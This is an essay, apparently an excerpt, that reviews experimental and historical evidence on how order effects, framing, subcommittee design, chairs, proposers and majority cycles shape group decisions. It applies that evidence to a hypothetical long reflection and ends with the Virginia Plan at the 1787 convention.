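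The order of the cases no longer had the effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect that was an important result in 2012. This time, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. But only 66 philosophers who didn't know about earlier research of this kind took the version closest to the original experiment, too few for a fair repeat. Support for another principle did change with the choice of cases. In the Drop version, 32 per cent of philosophers said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22 per cent in the Push version. So there is strong evidence that order changes experts' judgements of particular cases, but weaker, mixed evidence that it changes the principles they accept, which would presumably matter more in a long reflection.

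*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers. But *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes judgements only of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable one comes immediately before. That rule is too strict, because judgements of Push and Drop also shifted in the 2015 experiment, although judgements of Switch shifted most. A convener who wanted to turn people against settlement might therefore begin with an ugly case that resembles it, such as a conquest.

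### Whether the changes are mistakes

Someone who changes their mind after hearing another case has not necessarily reasoned badly, because the new case may reveal a feature they had overlooked. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it sensible to prefer the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the second problem should then have produced the same pattern as the first, and that experts would have known the numbers were meant to be exact. They leave open whether some other explanation could make the shifts rational.

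In politics, a frame often gives people a different reason to consider. One frame for a debate about settlement might stress the lives it would create, and another the risk of war between colonies. A review by Druckman (2001) concluded that citizens sometimes respond to frames incompetently but mostly use them in a competent and well-reasoned way. A convener who stresses one true consideration may therefore be helping participants to think, but there is a danger that they never hear the other considerations.

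### Talking to people who saw another version

The philosophers in these experiments answered alone, whereas people in a long reflection would talk to one another. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested the effect of conversation in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some then discussed the issue in groups where everyone had read the same article, and others in groups that included readers of both. The article's emphasis still affected opinions in the same-article groups, but the effect disappeared in the mixed groups.

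Discussion may succeed where 15 seconds of private reflection failed, provided that somebody in the group has heard the other side. Organisers of real assemblies commonly give all participants the same briefing. If a convener did this for 10 billion people, their discussion could resemble one of the uniform groups. The campaign finance experiment also used articles that stressed different reasons. It did not test the order of moral cases or a pure change of wording, such as describing the same outcome in terms of deaths instead of lives saved.

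Newer work supports conversation more generally. Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. They randomly assigned people to discuss it online, deliberate alone or only receive information. Discussion brought more benefits than deliberating alone on several measures. But *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites earlier findings that deliberation can reduce or increase polarisation, depending on the group's composition and the setting.

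### From minutes to generations

The trolley experiments lasted minutes and gave people no feedback, so we cannot infer from them how large an order effect would be after a century of argument. They do show that knowing a problem well, or pausing over it briefly, is not enough to remove the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that sufficiently expert people would resist it. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, to change her view with the order of the cases.

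Field experiments run longer, but they measure the effects of deliberation as a whole. In "America in One Room", more than 500 randomly selected US voters met to deliberate on five major issues. Fishkin, Bradburn and colleagues (2024) found that the participants' voting intentions and behaviour differed from a control group's about a year later. A well-designed meeting can therefore have lasting effects, and presumably a slanted one can too. However, this experiment did not vary the order or wording of the questions.

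The history of philosophy provides a rough test of whether order effects last for decades. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka quoted a suggestion he made in 2008 about a family of trolley cases in which most philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley. He suggested that their views might depend on which of these cases became famous first. Otsuka had shown students a bridge case, similar to Push, and then a new member of the family, before they had seen the standard problem. Most of those willing to give an opinion judged the killing wrong in both. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's final view. This is weak evidence that an order effect seen in a questionnaire need not last through a long debate.

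Over generations, an early order effect could fade as people met the same questions in many different orders, or become entrenched if later participants inherited the first answers as settled premises. The rules for reopening questions would largely determine which happened. Rotating the person who writes the questions helps only if successors may ask old questions again, because otherwise the first writer's choices will limit every later writer.

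Lotteries are more useful when several groups work in parallel, because the members of a single assembly cannot find out what they would have concluded if they had started with a different question. A convener could randomly assign different orders and wordings to separate panels, compare their answers, and bring members of different panels together to discuss disagreements. This would both measure and reduce the effect of order and wording.

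## Experiments with organisers, chairs and proposers

The setters in these models know what everyone wants, and the voters either look ahead perfectly or not at all. Real organisers know less and deal with people who may reason badly, return favours or bear grudges. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how much control an organiser keeps under those conditions, mostly in laboratories where students vote for money.

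### The flying club

The economist Charles Plott and his colleague Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which types. Plott and Levine (1978) report in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

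*On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) sets out a theory of how an agenda influences what a group chooses and applies it to a real case. The club's decision was one of the starting points for the research.

The theory concerns how an agenda groups the options. If members first vote on the number of planes, for example, they eliminate fleets of any other size before comparing individual fleets, so they must judge each group as a whole. Suppose five members must choose among four fleets, W, X, Y and Z. Two members rank them X, W, Z, Y, two rank them Y, W, X, Z, and one ranks them Z, W, Y, X. W is everybody's second choice. It is also the Condorcet winner, because it beats X and Y by three votes to two and Z by four to one.

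The organiser sorts the fleets into two pairs. Members vote for one pair and then choose between the two fleets in it. The result depends on how members compare the pairs.

| First vote | Winner if members back the pair containing their favourite | Winner if members avoid the pair containing their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| W and X against Y and Z | Z | W |
| W and Y against X and Z | X | W |
| W and Z against X and Y | Y | W |

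If members go by their favourites, the organiser can make X, Y or Z win, but not W, the fleet that would beat each of the others. If members avoid their last choices or look ahead, W wins every time. An organiser therefore has to know how people judge a group of options as well as which options they like.

A single meeting cannot show what the same members would have chosen under a different agenda, so Levine and Plott also ran several series of laboratory experiments. They concluded that the way an agenda groups the options is a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically. In the 1978 article, they wrote that an organiser can apparently control a decision through the agenda alone in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew the limits of those circumstances.

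### Steering a group by dividing it

Almost forty years later, Plott and Merlob (2017) gave the organiser a harder task. In the experiments in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, the organiser could only divide people and options between two subcommittees and set the subcommittees' rules. The organiser could not change the list of options, offer rewards or decide who proposed what.

Each of two groups of ten Caltech students had to choose one of 15 options, labelled A to O. Students earned $2.50 if the group chose their first-ranked option, and the payment fell in equal steps to 17 cents for their last-ranked option. The designer, who knew all the rankings, split each group into two subcommittees of five and gave each subcommittee seven options. Option O, which everyone ranked last, was the default. Any member could propose replacing the current option, and if another member seconded the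 proposal, the subcommittee voted on it. The whole group then voted between the two subcommittees' choices. The students sat at separate computers and could not talk to one another.

The full group had a Condorcet winner, A, which would beat every other option by at least six votes to four. In earlier experiments, committees whose members could propose freely usually chose the Condorcet winner, so the designer was trying to move the group away from the result it would probably have reached by itself.

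The designer picks a target, finds a weaker option that the target would beat in the full group, and arranges the subcommittees so that one chooses the target and the other chooses the weaker option. When the target was H, the main obstacle was A, which six of the ten students preferred to H. The designer gave A and H to the same subcommittee and staffed it with three of the four students who preferred H and two of the six who preferred A, so a majority of its members preferred H. The designer arranged for the other subcommittee to favour L, which H would beat by six votes to four.

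H won five of the six trials in which it was the target. In the sixth, the other subcommittee chose D instead of L, and D won the final vote. Across five targets, the target won 27 of 30 trials, while A won only one. K won all six of its trials as the target, even though eight of the other options would have beaten it in the full group.

The students made this easy because about 94 per cent of their votes went to whichever of the two options the voter liked better. Most of the exceptions were votes to keep O for the moment, which never blocked a change. Members did not know one another's rankings, so they could hardly have predicted which option the other subcommittee would send to the final vote.

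Plott and Merlob stress that the method needs the subcommittees to stay apart, because if members of both could meet, they might agree to vote for A wherever it came up. The method also benefits from a default that everybody dislikes, and it might fail completely if everybody preferred the default to the alternatives. Between trials, the experimenters relabelled the options and swapped the rankings among the students, so nobody could notice that the same popular option kept disappearing before the final vote. People in a reflection lasting centuries would have time to notice, if they could see every subcommittee's records.

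A convener who has to split "What is of value?" among working groups would have much the same power as this designer. One group could consider futures in which humanity settles other stars and another those in which it stays at home, with a final vote between the two groups' choices. If the convener also chose the members, the option most people preferred could lose in its own group and never reach the final vote, even though the division of labour would look sensible.

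Choosing the members by lot would remove much of this power. Students who preferred H to A would have been a majority in only 66 of the 252 possible groups of five drawn from the ten, or about a quarter. In a subcommittee of 101 people drawn from a large population with the same six-to-four split, the chance would be about 2 per cent. When the full population has a clear Condorcet winner, that option will usually win in any large subcommittee that resembles the population, so the convener's grouping of options matters less. With a majority cycle, the grouping still matters, because an option that goes straight to the final vote has the same advantage as one introduced last.

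### When people can see the power

In the second half of each session, Plott and Merlob gave each subcommittee a chair. Only the chair could second a proposal to change the current option, unless the chair had made the proposal, in which case someone else had to second it. The chair could therefore veto almost every change. The instructions called the chair a "convener", but the role was much narrower than that of a convener who sets up a long reflection.

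The designer now kept the subcommittees the same and changed only the chairs, always aiming for the chair's favourite option. This requires knowing only what possible chairs want, not what everybody wants, but it is less precise. A chair can block any change away from their favourite, but cannot get the subcommittee to adopt it without a majority. The subcommittee may therefore stop at any option that no majority including the chair wants to replace. In the subcommittee that considered A, there were always two or three such options, and A was always among them. If each was equally likely to win, the designer could expect to succeed in 12 of 30 trials. The target won ten, and A won nine.

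At the end, the students answered a questionnaire about both versions.

| | Without chairs | With chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials won by the designer's target | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Trials won by A, the Condorcet winner | 1 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Students who thought the results reflected preferences | 80% | 25% |
| Students who thought the process was fair | 55% | 15% |

The students had more confidence in the version that gave the designer more control and almost always excluded the group's Condorcet winner. Plott and Merlob think the students objected to one member's obvious advantage and did not notice how the designer had divided them up.

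This evidence has some weaknesses. Only 20 students took part, so the gap in perceived fairness is between 11 people and three. Everyone met the chairs in the second half, and the contrast with the first may have made the chairs' power seem worse. The two halves also differed in more than their chairs. In the second half, A was always in a subcommittee where it would have won under ordinary majority rule, which helps explain why it won more often. Finally, a student who sees only their own ranking has little basis for judging whether a result reflects everyone's rankings.

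But the last point also applies to a long reflection. Participants can see who chairs a discussion more easily than they can see how a working group's membership has shaped its conclusion. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the process is neutral. Repeating some of the discussions with different members would be a much better test.

These results also suggest that rotating chairs has limits. Different members served as chair, because the designer changed the chairs to suit each target, but most students still thought the process unfair. Even if a more regular rotation had satisfied them, it would have addressed only the chairs' veto. The designer had more control in the first half, when there were no chairs to rotate.

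### Chairs who only choose the order

Some chairs have far less power. They decide only which question comes first, and cannot block proposals or choose members. Two laboratory studies of such chairs reached different results, mainly because voters in only one study knew what the other voters wanted.

In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) studied committees voting on a list of unrelated proposals, each decided separately. Every member had one ordinary vote on each proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any one of them. Members knew how strongly they felt about each proposal but not how others felt. The chair chose the order of the votes. One worry was that a chair might save their favourite proposal until the other members had used their bonus votes, and then push it through.

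In theory, the order of proposals can also act as a signal. If members know, for instance, that the chair's top priority never comes first, they know the chair will not use the bonus vote on the first proposal. They can then use their own bonus votes there and avoid competing with the chair on later proposals. This helps the chair, but the effect was very small in every case Casella calculated. In the laboratory, people had trouble working out such signals and mostly used the bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most. The results showed no bias in the chair's favour.

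The main reason is that passing one proposal in Casella's committees did not affect the others, so order could matter only because of the bonus vote. In a decision like the flying club's, choosing a fleet of seven planes rules out every fleet of six. A long reflection would have few questions as independent as the committees' proposals, because answers about population, animals and settlement tend to affect one another.

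Order can still matter with unrelated proposals if people trade favours. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) had committees of three University of Konstanz students vote on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two from each of the other two. If all three passed, each member gained two points overall. But selfish members who looked ahead would reject all three, because each proposal hurt two of the three and nobody could make a binding promise to return a favour.

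The students often supported one another's proposals anyway, especially early ones. Someone whose own proposal was still to come had a reason to help others and hope for help in return, while someone whose proposal had already passed could ignore the rest. In some sessions a computer drew the order at random, and in others a chair chose it. The ballot was secret in some sessions and open in others. The table shows how often members voted for a proposal that would lose them points.

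| Position of the proposal | Random order, secret ballot | Chair's order, secret ballot | Random order, open ballot | Chair's order, open ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| Second | 22% | 32% | 40% | 51% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 15% | 28% |

Going first was a large advantage, and the chairs used it. They put their own proposals first 61 per cent of the time and last 8 per cent, and they chose first place more often as they gained experience. So control over the order shifted results towards the chair, even though nobody could leave anything off the list.

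The other members noticed who had gained from the chair's choice. When a chair's own proposal came first in an open ballot, 87 per cent of the members placed second voted for it, compared with 60 per cent of those placed last. In a secret ballot, the figures were 54 and 19 per cent. Members in last place had little to lose by refusing, since their own proposals would probably fail anyway. This resistance did not stop chairs from putting themselves first, partly because the second member's support was enough to pass the chair's proposal.

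However, chairs also sometimes helped the other members. In secret ballots, chairs whose proposals had passed first voted for the last member's proposal 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for other members in the same position. Committees also passed more proposals on average with a chair than without one, 2.16 against 1.75 in open ballots and 1.53 against 1.14 in secret ones. This left the group better off in total, although the increase was statistically clear only when the chair gave up first place and went second.

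Fischbacher and Schudy attribute the contrast with Casella's result to what their students knew. The students knew exactly what each proposal was worth to everyone, and with an open ballot they could also see who had helped them. Public voting records would have a similar effect in a long reflection. They let people hold representatives to account, but they also make it easier for groups to trade votes, such as one that wants large nature reserves in space and one that wants rapid settlement. Whoever chose the order of votes could then put an ally's question first, while the other groups still had a reason to help.

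Going first was an advantage even when the order was drawn at random. In open ballots, members were more than four times as likely to support another person's proposal when it came first as when it came last. A lottery only gives everyone an equal chance of going first, and luck can even out over the 12 rounds these students played but not over a single decision.

### Do proposers take what they could?

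Members who can write their own proposals have more to gain. In theory, the first proposer can take everything if members can predict who will propose next. Casella notes that proposers in laboratory experiments have regularly gained less from their position than Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining model predicts. Agranov and colleagues designed their experiment to find out why.

Committees of three students divided a sum of money by majority vote. If they rejected every offer, each student received a default share. The researchers varied the number of rounds from one to three and recruited students from Caltech and the University of California at Irvine. They analysed only the second half of each session, when the students had already played the game several times.

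In three-round games at Irvine, researchers also varied what students knew about the next proposer. Some students learned the next proposer's name a round early, some learned of one person who would not propose next, and some learned nothing.

| What members knew about the next proposer | First proposer's predicted average share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| One person who would not be next | 76% |
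| The person's name | 100% |

In all these games, first proposers whose offers passed kept between 41 and 44 per cent on average, and the small differences did not follow the predicted pattern. Publishing the next proposer's name early, which is dangerous in theory, therefore made no measurable difference to the students at Irvine. At Caltech, where students always learned the name a round early, first proposers kept about half.

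Generosity does not explain this well, because the same kinds of students drove hard bargains in shorter games. In the one-round game, the default shares were 5 per cent for the proposer, 5 per cent for one of the others and 90 per cent for the third member. The other member with 5 per cent was the cheaper partner, and proposers who offered that member a two-way deal tried to keep an average of 77 per cent for themselves at Caltech and 70 per cent at Irvine.

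In the two-round game, the first proposer can easily choose the wrong partner. The two proposers have default shares of 5 per cent each, and the third member again has 90 per cent. Like Carol in the earlier example, the third member is the weaker partner, because the second proposer would leave them out. Their large default share, however, makes them look harder to win over. At Caltech, 12 per cent of two-way offers went to the wrong partner, the second proposer, compared with about two-thirds at Irvine.

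The next table shows how offers changed as the games got longer. The three-round figures are for games in which everyone knew that someone else would propose next.

| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way offers to the wrong partner, Caltech | 0% | 12% | 25% |
| Two-way offers to the wrong partner, Irvine | 1% | 66% | 46% |
| Offers of an equal split, Caltech | 15% | 25% | 60% |
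| Offers of an equal split, Irvine | 14% | 51% | 83% |

An equal split here includes an even division between two members that gives the third nothing. In three-round games with a known next proposer, such divisions made up 37 per cent of the first offers that passed at Caltech and about 41 per cent at Irvine. Only 15 per cent of the successful offers at Caltech gave all three members equal shares, compared with 39 per cent at Irvine. The longer games therefore made the proposer less dominant, but one member still often got nothing.

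Agranov and colleagues explain the shift by the difficulty of the game. A proposer who cannot tell which partner is weak, or who doubts that the weak partner knows it, risks rejection by asking for too much, whereas half each is a safe offer. The votes support this explanation. Once people's own share was taken into account, the inequality of an offer made them more likely to vote no in three-round games but had no detectable effect in one-round games. Given how the others voted, the most profitable offer in a three-round game kept only 53 per cent for the proposer at Caltech and 51 per cent at Irvine. Selfish proposers who predicted these votes would therefore have offered close to an equal two-way split.

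### Would better reasoners exploit more?

The comparison between the universities suggests that they would, up to a point. Caltech students average 795 in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university admissions test, against 675 at Irvine. In the longer games, they were better at finding the weak partner, offered fewer equal splits and kept more for themselves. The gap was clearest in the two-round game, where a proposer has to think only one step further ahead. With three rounds, Caltech proposers also moved towards equal splits, though less often than those at Irvine.

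The Caltech and Irvine students may have differed in more than reasoning, such as in what they had studied or what they expected of one another. The researchers also varied knowledge of the next proposer only at Irvine, where students struggled most with the longer games, so we do not know whether Caltech students would have kept less if they had not known in advance who would propose next.

A better clue is that the researchers chose the default shares in the one-round game to approximate what players in the three-round game would expect if they had correctly worked out the last two rounds. Students in the one-round game were in effect playing the three-round game with those last two rounds already worked out for them. Students at both universities found the weak partner almost every time and tried to keep at least 70 per cent in offers to that person.

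This matters for a long reflection because its participants should be much better at such calculations than today's students. MacAskill imagined a civilisation with far more intelligence and knowledge, and AI advisers could work through the later rounds for anyone who asked. Voters would have the same help, but in these games it would give weak partners more reason to accept poor offers, by correcting the mistaken confidence that led some students to hold out for more. Members who cared about fairness for its own sake could still refuse, but there is little sign of this in the votes in the simplest games.

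The prediction's failure at Irvine is therefore a poor reason to publish a fixed order of proposers far in advance. In the laboratory, drawing each name at the last moment made no measurable difference to the first proposer's share. It would also give some protection if later participants reasoned as well as the theory assumes.

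## How common majority cycles are and whether discussion removes them

The power a chair gains from choosing the order of two-way votes depends on how often groups have no option that would beat every other. Political scientists have argued for more than forty years about how often that happens. For ordinary elections, researchers can now answer this fairly clearly from ranked ballots, but it is harder to say how far their answer applies to a long reflection.

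### Riker's cases and Mackie's reply

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles make the results of majority voting arbitrary. *Can Populism Be Defended?* explains that he meant no result can reflect the true structure of cyclic preferences, not that results are random or unpredictable. His reason was that different voting rules produce different winners from the same opinions, and we have no obvious way to tell which rule is best. Riker also thought that manipulation was frequent but hard to identify. In passages quoted in the blog post *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, he concluded that even honest results are meaningless, since nobody can distinguish them from manipulated ones.

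Riker's best-known example was the US presidential election of 1860, which Abraham Lincoln won. Each voter chose only one candidate, so Riker had to estimate how voters would have ranked all four. His estimates produced a cycle among Lincoln, Stephen Douglas and John Bell.

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) re-examined every serious historical illustration of cycling, including Riker's example of the 1860 US presidential election. According to *1860 and electoral systems* (2008), a blog post about the book, he found that Douglas would have won under any common method more accurate than plurality voting, including pairwise comparison. Riker also cited the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in territory gained from Mexico. Mackie argues that Riker misread the vote in the congressional record and that there was no cycle. In the chapter *Other cycles debunked*, he reviewed all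 the remaining published claims he could find. He concluded that cycles and agenda control are not frequent, harmful or incurable enough to count against democracy.

Hinich (2005), in a review of *Democracy Defended*, called Mackie's interpretations excessively argumentative. Mackie had the same problem as Riker with at least the 1860 election, because nobody recorded the voters' full rankings. Mackie's work removes most of the historical evidence for cycles, but it cannot establish how often they occur.

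### What ranked ballots show

Some elections now ask voters to rank the candidates, so researchers can compare every pair directly. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) has the largest recent collection of data from these elections.

| Source | Elections or polls | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
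| Small online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

Only 16 of the 1,936 real elections (0.8 per cent) lacked a Condorcet winner. If voters ranked the candidates at random, about a quarter of large elections with five candidates (the American average) would lack one.

The two American cycles were also very close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have beaten every other candidate. But Riker's point holds where there is no Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić's method for choosing a winner agreed with three established methods in only six of the 16 elections.

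The online polls lack a Condorcet winner much more often, partly because they are small. Those with a winner had an average of nine options and 33 voters. In groups of that size two options often tie, and ties, like cycles, can leave a poll without a winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in another collection, which includes sports results treated as votes. In 86 per cent of its cases one option beat every other, and in a further 8 per cent one option beat or tied with every other. For rankings of cities, the figures were 37 and 28 per cent, so about a third had no unbeaten option. The frequency of cycles evidently depends a great deal on what people are ranking.

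Elections also differ from a long reflection in ways that make cycles look rarer. Parties and nomination rules have already cut the field to a handful of candidates. Elections also don't test the case the chaos theorem covers, in which an agenda setter can invent new proposals on several questions at once. The figures count only cycles at the top. A cycle among the losing options is harmless unless someone removes the winner from the list, as a convener might.

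The voting rule can matter even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Kiss won under the city's runoff system and Wright would have won under plurality voting, though a majority preferred Montroll to each of them. Riker was probably wrong about how common cycles are, but he was right that rules can decide a result.

*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) explains why we should expect cycles to be rare in large electorates. Cycles are most likely when every ranking is equally common. A slight tilt towards some rankings usually makes the chance of a cycle fall towards zero as the number of voters grows. List adds that some tilts do not have this effect, but considers them more contrived.

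Suppose 17 per cent of a population holds each of the rankings of Ruth, Tomas and Ines, and the rest divide evenly among the other three possible rankings. Majorities then form a cycle, with each future beating the next by about 50.3 per cent to 49.7. Among MacAskill's 10 billion participants, that small tilt towards their rankings would make a cycle practically certain.

### How discussion could help

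Discussion might prevent cycles by making preferences single-peaked, as the median voter theorem requires. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite in either direction. People can still disagree completely about which option is best.

This rules out cycles because, of any three options on such a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. Anyone who prefers the left option to the middle one must therefore also prefer it to the right one. So if a majority prefers left to middle, a majority also prefers left to right, and the right option cannot complete a cycle by beating the left. The same argument works with left and right swapped. In the original cycle, each future is some delegate's last choice, so none can go in the middle of a line that fits all three delegates. Ines's changed ranking,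 C, B, A, removed the cycle because the line A, B, C then fitted everyone.

The political theorist David Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (Dryzek and List 2003) develops this idea to answer the claim that majority decisions are unstable or meaningless. List describes three steps. People first agree what the issue is about, then agree where each option lies on a scale for that issue, and finally each choose a favourite position and rank the options by their distance from it. In a debate about energy, they might agree that the choice is between low cost and a clean environment, and that gas lies between coal and wind, but still disagree about how much to pay for clean air. Single-peaked preferences also ensure that nobody can gain by voting dishonestly under majority rule.

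Riker accepted that a shared line would prevent cycles, but expected discussion to produce one only on minor issues.

### Thirteen issues before and after discussion

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts and then answer the same questions again. Between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options on each issue.

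The researchers looked for the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and used the share that fitted it as their measure of closeness to single-peakedness. If nobody is indifferent between options, this share is at least two-thirds with three options, one-third with four and about 13 per cent with five. The table gives averages.

| Issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that had received little attention (electricity policies in Texas, sharing of property taxes around New Haven) | 49% | 63% |
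| Three sets of broad goals for electricity in Texas | 31% | 42% |
| Three well-known issues (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 75% | 74% |
| All thirteen | 51% | 61% |

The largest change was on tax sharing, from 52 to 80 per cent. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so participants had not simply come to share a favourite. Rankings on the well-known issues did not become more single-peaked overall, which might seem to support Riker, but List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being well known. Even on the well-known issues, closeness to single-peakedness rose by 8 points among participants who later scored high on a factual test and fell by 11 among the rest.

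But all thirteen issues had an unbeaten option both before and after the discussion, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. The polls show that discussion can give opinions a structure that makes cycles less likely, but this is weaker evidence that discussion removes cycles than seeing one disappear would be. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* warns that studies finding no effect of deliberation may go unpublished. List considers it an open question whether the effect would extend to a whole electorate.

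Discussion changed which option was unbeaten on eight of the thirteen issues. Australian participants favoured a directly elected president before the discussion and one appointed by parliament after it, while people from the original sample who did not attend still favoured direct election. If this is typical, whoever organises the discussion may have more influence over the result than whoever orders the votes.

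### Who chooses the line

Agreeing on how to arrange the options along a line protects a group from a chair who orders the votes, but it gives power to anyone who can choose the line. Suppose the three delegates from the original cycle accept an organiser's description of the issue, which places the three futures on a line. Each delegate keeps the same favourite and ranks the other two futures by their distance from it. As before, A is the single shared plan, B is independent groups, and C is staying in the solar system.

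| The issue as the organiser describes it | Order on the line | Who changes their ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large a project should humanity attempt? | C, B, A | Ines | B |
| How much disorder should humanity risk? | C, A, B | Tomas | A |
| How much power should one authority have? | B, C, A | Ruth | C |

Whichever future the organiser places in the middle wins. Each description is reasonable and removes the cycle by persuading one delegate to change their second choice. An organiser who picks the description has as much control here as a chair who picks the order of votes, and drawing the chair by lot would not reduce the organiser's control.

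The polls provide some evidence on whether this happens in practice. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax sharing. Closeness on tax sharing rose mostly or entirely around the time each group discussed it, so reading the briefing materials at home was probably not the main cause. However, closeness rose most on this issue, and the organisers had written the four tax-sharing options as steps on a scale, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to state requirements. List and colleagues acknowledge that this wording suggested a natural order.

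The Texas polls are harder to explain by the organisers' influence. Two of them offered one list of four policies, and three others offered a second list. Among polls with the same list, the line that fitted best after discussion varied. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since each sample had only about 200 people, but we would expect the lines to be more similar if the materials had determined them. The differences also make it less likely that participants were discovering the one natural way to see the issue.

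List and colleagues also considered whether participants were copying the rankings of political leaders. They point out that closeness rose by 15 points among better-informed participants and by only 5 among the others. This is evidence against thoughtless copying, but not against influence from the organisers, because the people who learned most may also have absorbed more of the organisers' description.

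A better test would give separate groups different descriptions of the same issue and see whether they settled on different lines. The framing experiments give some reason to expect they would, at least if each group saw only one description. Organisers can also have opposing sides write the options together. Democracy's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* describes a deliberative poll on reforms to American democracy for which liberal and conservative political scientists jointly compiled the proposals. This guards against a partisan list, though not against assumptions that both sides share.

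### Whether disputes about values fit on one line

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue that agreement on a line requires much more than it seems to. People must accept the same two values as the important ones and treat them as exact opposites, so that a gain in fairness, say, is always a loss in productivity. They must also give the words the same meaning and agree on the facts about every option. Real disputes are often about these things. Feminists, libertarians and conservatives all appeal to gender equality, but one can consider a maternity leave policy egalitarian while another considers it unequal. Ottonelli and Porello add that people can reach the same ranking for different reasons, so a group might find it easier to agree on what to do than on what the issue is about.

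The broad goals in the Texas polls, such as low cost, a clean environment and new jobs, are the closest thing in the data to ultimate values. On the two lists with five goals, only about a third of participants fitted the best line after discussion. Longer lists are harder to fit, so List and colleagues also use a scale that corrects for length, from 0 for the lowest possible closeness to 1 for a perfect fit. In the three polls that asked about both goals and policies, each averaged about 0.29 after discussion. So the goals were no harder to place on a line than the policies, but neither came close to fitting.

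Ultimate values seem even less likely to fit on one line. Someone who thinks that animals count equally might hold any view about creating happy people or about how much freedom settlers should have. Each question might have its own scale, but a proposal that answers all three would need a position on all three scales.

A group can avoid cycles even if its members' rankings do not all fit a single line. List notes that it is enough if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. The polls had unbeaten options even though the rankings of about two-fifths of participants did not fit the best line. A reflection that voted on a short, fixed list of futures would therefore probably have a Condorcet winner, unless its members divided into camps like those of Ruth, Tomas and Ines. There would almost never be a Condorcet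 winner if a setter could keep combining answers to several questions into new proposals.

Ottonelli and Porello warn that if a convener tries to solve this by pressing everyone to accept one description of the issue, people who see it differently may appear irrational, even though they have only rejected the terms of the debate. In a long reflection, some of these people might have noticed a moral consideration that everyone else missed.

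## Conventions, councils and citizens' assemblies with an appointed agenda

People who deliberate for months or years can challenge whoever wrote the list of options, which voters in an election can rarely do. The records of real assemblies show how such challenges go, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody can rerun a convention with a different first draft. When members adopt most of what the organisers proposed, the organisers may have changed the outcome or only guessed correctly what the members wanted. These explanations are easiest to tell apart where the members' recorded votes conflict with the organisers' plans.

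### The Virginia Plan

In 1787 delegates from the American states met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that loosely joined their states. *How time and deliberation built a nation* (Cohen and Hardwick, 2026) recounts that the Virginians brought their own plan for a stronger central government. The convention had a quorum from 25 May, but Yoo (2019) dates the start of serious work to 29 May, when Edmund Randolph of Virginia submitted the plan as fifteen resolutions. American Heritage's *Madison's Radical Agenda* attributes the plan's early success to the lack of a rival. James Madison had prepared it with great care, and none of the moderates, who wanted only to adjust the Articles, brought equally clear proposals. The Virginians became the convention's first agenda setters by arriving prepared, although they had not convened it.

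In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) calls the Virginia Plan the basis for discussion and, in the end, the skeleton of the Constitution. The delegates first revised the plan's resolutions in a committee of the whole convention, then debated that committee's report, and then debated a detailed draft based on the report. At each stage they were amending the plan or a text derived from it. The table shows which of its main provisions survived and which did not.

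| | Virginia Plan | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Basic structure | A national legislature, executive and courts, largely independent of the states | Kept |
| Lower house | The people elect it | Kept |
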